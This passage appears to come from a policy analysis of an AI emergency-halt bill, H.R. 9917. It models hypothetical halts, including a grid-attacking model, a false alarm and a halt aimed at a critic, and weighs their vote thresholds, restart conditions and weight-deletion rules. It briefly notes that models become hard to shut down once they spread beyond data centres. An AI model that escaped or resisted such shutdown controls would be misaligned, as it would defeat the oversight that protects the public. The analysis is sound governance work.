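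The rule also doesn't help the firms that can't do their books for 26 days. They could have kept an older version of the agent ready. After the June order, Anthropic set up something similar on a small scale. When its new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model answers instead. TechTarget advises companies to cover such interruptions in their contracts with AI suppliers before any law requires it.

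### Eight months of danger and no repair

**Day 0.** Tests show that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the equipment that controls power grids. The official halts it.

**Days 3 to 35.** The ability is part of the model's general skill at programming, and every safeguard the company tries fails within days. The panel renews the order three times with at least 17 votes, and the third renewal starts the outside review.

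**Day 56.** The reviewers confirm that the model is too dangerous for the public. But they let 200 hospitals and laboratories use it under supervision, which reduces the company's loss to $6 million a day. The panel renews this narrower order every 21 days.

**Day 240.** The grid operators finish replacing the vulnerable equipment.

On day 245, the panel lets the order expire, and the official withdraws the conditions. The halt has cost about $1.7 billion, but it would have cost $2.45 billion without the reviewers' decision.

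One of these votes could easily have failed. If each member independently has an 85% chance of backing each renewal, the chance that all eleven 21-day renewals pass is about 80%. A failed vote wouldn't put the model back into service, because the conditions survive. But the official could not add a condition if a new danger appeared, and the company could ask a judge to remove the existing ones, which would leave public safety dependent on that judge's reading of the test results.

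The rule's main weakness here is that the halt turns into a ban without a decision by the legislature. The company cannot meet the conditions, and if it had $600 million in cash on day 0, it would run out of money about a week after the reviewers' decision. The rule should require the reviewers to tell the legislature on day 56 that no repair is in sight, so that elected members can decide whether to ban the model or help the company survive.

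By then the company may be tempted to restart anyway, and the rule sets no penalty for doing so. H.R. 9917's maximum fine of $20 million a day would be twice what this company loses each day, but only about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

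The rule also assumes that the official acts on day 0, but people often fail to act even when stopping is easy. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. An official who has to switch off a profitable model on uncertain evidence has more reasons to hesitate than the riders did, and under the rule, nobody else can start the halt.

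### A halt used against a critic

**Day 0.** Two days after a company publishes a report criticising how the police use AI, the official halts the company's main model, saying the company "cannot be trusted".

**Day 3.** The official's only condition is that the company restore the government's confidence. The government chose 12 of the 20 panel members, and all 12 vote to extend the order.

**Day 14.** The same twelve votes are exactly enough for the 60% renewal.

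**Day 35.** The next renewal needs 14 votes, so it fails and the order expires. The official refuses to withdraw the condition.

**Day 40.** A judge removes the condition, since there is no evidence behind it, and the model restarts. The halt has cost $400 million.

The rule ends the abuse, but 40 days is long enough to punish the company and frighten others into silence. Because the third renewal failed, the outside review never began, so nobody has to find out why the official issued the order. If the government had chosen 14 members, the halt would have lasted until the reviewers ended it on day 56. If it had also chosen the reviewers, only the ordinary courts could have helped the company.

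Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that H.R. 9917 was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve emergencies. A dispute from early 2026 supports his concern, although in that case the government stopped using a company's models rather than switching them off for everyone. Anthropic had publicly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

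Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures had been taken. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic could disable its models during a war, but the company had no way to do so and could have explained this if anyone had asked. Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before a hearing, but found that the government had shown no urgency.

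Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a temporary block 17 days later. The final ruling came on 27 August, six months after the dispute began. In the meantime, one partner had moved a government contract to a competing model, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns. If the judge in the invented case also took 17 days, the model would stay off until day 52.

The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains that this case concerned a separate designation, made under a different statute, that the company was still fighting when Lin ruled. That may be why a Pentagon official still called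 Anthropic a designated risk after her ruling, as Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports. Clause 10 would prevent an official from renewing a halt under a different statute, but not from punishing the company in other ways, such as cancelling its contracts.

### The same cases under two simpler rules

Under an open-ended order, the halt lasts until the official lifts it. In the table, this is assumed to happen 18 days after the model is known to be safe, because the Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 order after 18 days. Under simple-majority renewal, the same panel votes on the same dates, but 11 votes are always enough to renew the halt. There are no restart conditions and no outside review, and the system restarts when a vote fails.

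| Case | Illustrative rule | Open-ended order | Simple-majority renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 3 days, $30 million | 20 days, $200 million | 3 days, $30 million |
| Flaw repaired in three weeks | 26 days, $260 million | 39 days, $390 million | 35 days, $350 million |
| Eight months with no repair | 245 days, partly open from day 56, $1.7 billion | 258 days, $2.6 billion | 245 days, $2.5 billion |
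| Halt against a critic | 40 days, $400 million | Until the official gives in or a court acts | Until the panel changes or a court acts |

In the false alarm, a simple majority works as well as the full rule, because only the early vote affects the outcome. It does not help the critic, because the government already has a majority.

In the eight-month case, a simple majority is safe only while support for the halt is high. Suppose a misleading report from the company lowers each member's chance of backing renewal to 65%. There would then be about a three in four chance that at least one of the eleven renewal votes fails, which would let the dangerous model restart. Under the illustrative rule, a failed vote would be even more likely, but the restart conditions would keep the model off.

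The open-ended order can't lapse because of a lost renewal vote, so it would be a reasonable choice, despite its drawbacks, if every emergency were like the grid case. But an official has to choose a rule before knowing which kind of emergency will come.

### Changing one clause at a time

**The cap.** If the threshold were capped at 80%, applying from the third 21-day renewal onwards, the chance of winning every vote in the eight-month case would fall from 80% to about 18%. The critic would gain nothing, because the halt already ends at the 70% step. If the cap were 60% instead, the eight-month halt would almost certainly win every vote, but the critic would be worse off. The government's twelve votes would be enough to extend the halt past day 35, and it would last until the reviewers ended it on day 56, at an extra cost of $160 million.

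If a system could restart unconditionally as soon as an order expired, the critic's model would return on day 35 instead of day 40, saving $50 million. But there would be a one in five chance that the model in the eight-month case restarted while the grid was still vulnerable. Adding the 80% threshold would raise that chance to about four in five. Keeping a system off until the official approves a restart would remove this danger, but it would let the official punish the critic indefinitely.

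Suppose that on day 100 of the eight-month case, intruders start copying the weights. If staff can disconnect the storage, clause 9 forbids deletion and the company keeps its model. If they can't, the exception for deletion lets the official and the judge permit it within the hour. Without the exception, the intruders would get a model that can attack power grids.

A wider exception would do more harm than good. Letting the official order deletion alone, on a general fear of theft, would save at most a few minutes in the theft case. But the official could also delete the harmless model on the first night of the false alarm out of fear, or the critic's model out of spite. At the retraining costs used in the earlier deletion example, the false alarm would cost about $1.9 billion instead of $30 million.

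The exception also becomes harder to justify as copies spread. Barnett and colleagues note that a model is fairly easy to shut down while it is confined to data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

### Questions to ask of a draft

Legislators could apply the lessons of these cases to H.R. 9917 now. The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Rep. Ted Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

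1. Can anyone else start a halt if the named official hesitates? In the grid case, nobody could. H.R. 9917 also gives the power to one person, the Secretary of Homeland Security.
2. Must the order describe the evidence well enough for others to test it? The false alarm ended on day 3 because testers could repeat the questions. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires a report to Congress but no statement of evidence to the company.
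3. Does the halt end unless someone renews it, and how soon is the first vote? With an open-ended order, the false alarm lasted 20 days.
4. Could the government supply all the votes for a renewal? Its twelve panel members kept the critic's model off for 35 days.
5. What happens to an unrepaired system if a vote fails? Under simple-majority renewal, the model that could attack power grids would restart.
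6. Can the operator meet every restart condition, and restart as soon as it has? The critic could not prove that it had restored the government's confidence, and the bookkeeping company would have waited until day 35 without clause 6.
7. Does every halt get an independent review, including a short one? The critic's halt cost $400 million and escaped review.
8. Can the reviewers narrow a halt as well as end it? This saved about $750 million in the grid case.
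9. Who has to decide what happens if no repair is in sight? The grid halt became a ban that no legislature had approved.
10. Who can permit a deletion, and on what evidence? With a wider exception, one official could have destroyed the harmless model or the critic's.
11. What will users do while the system is off, and is disobeying the order more expensive than obeying it? Thousands of firms had no bookkeeping for 26 days, and the company in the grid case had a growing incentive to restart illegally.
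12. Do the limits still apply if the official uses another law? Without clause 10, the official could have halted the critic's model again on day 35.
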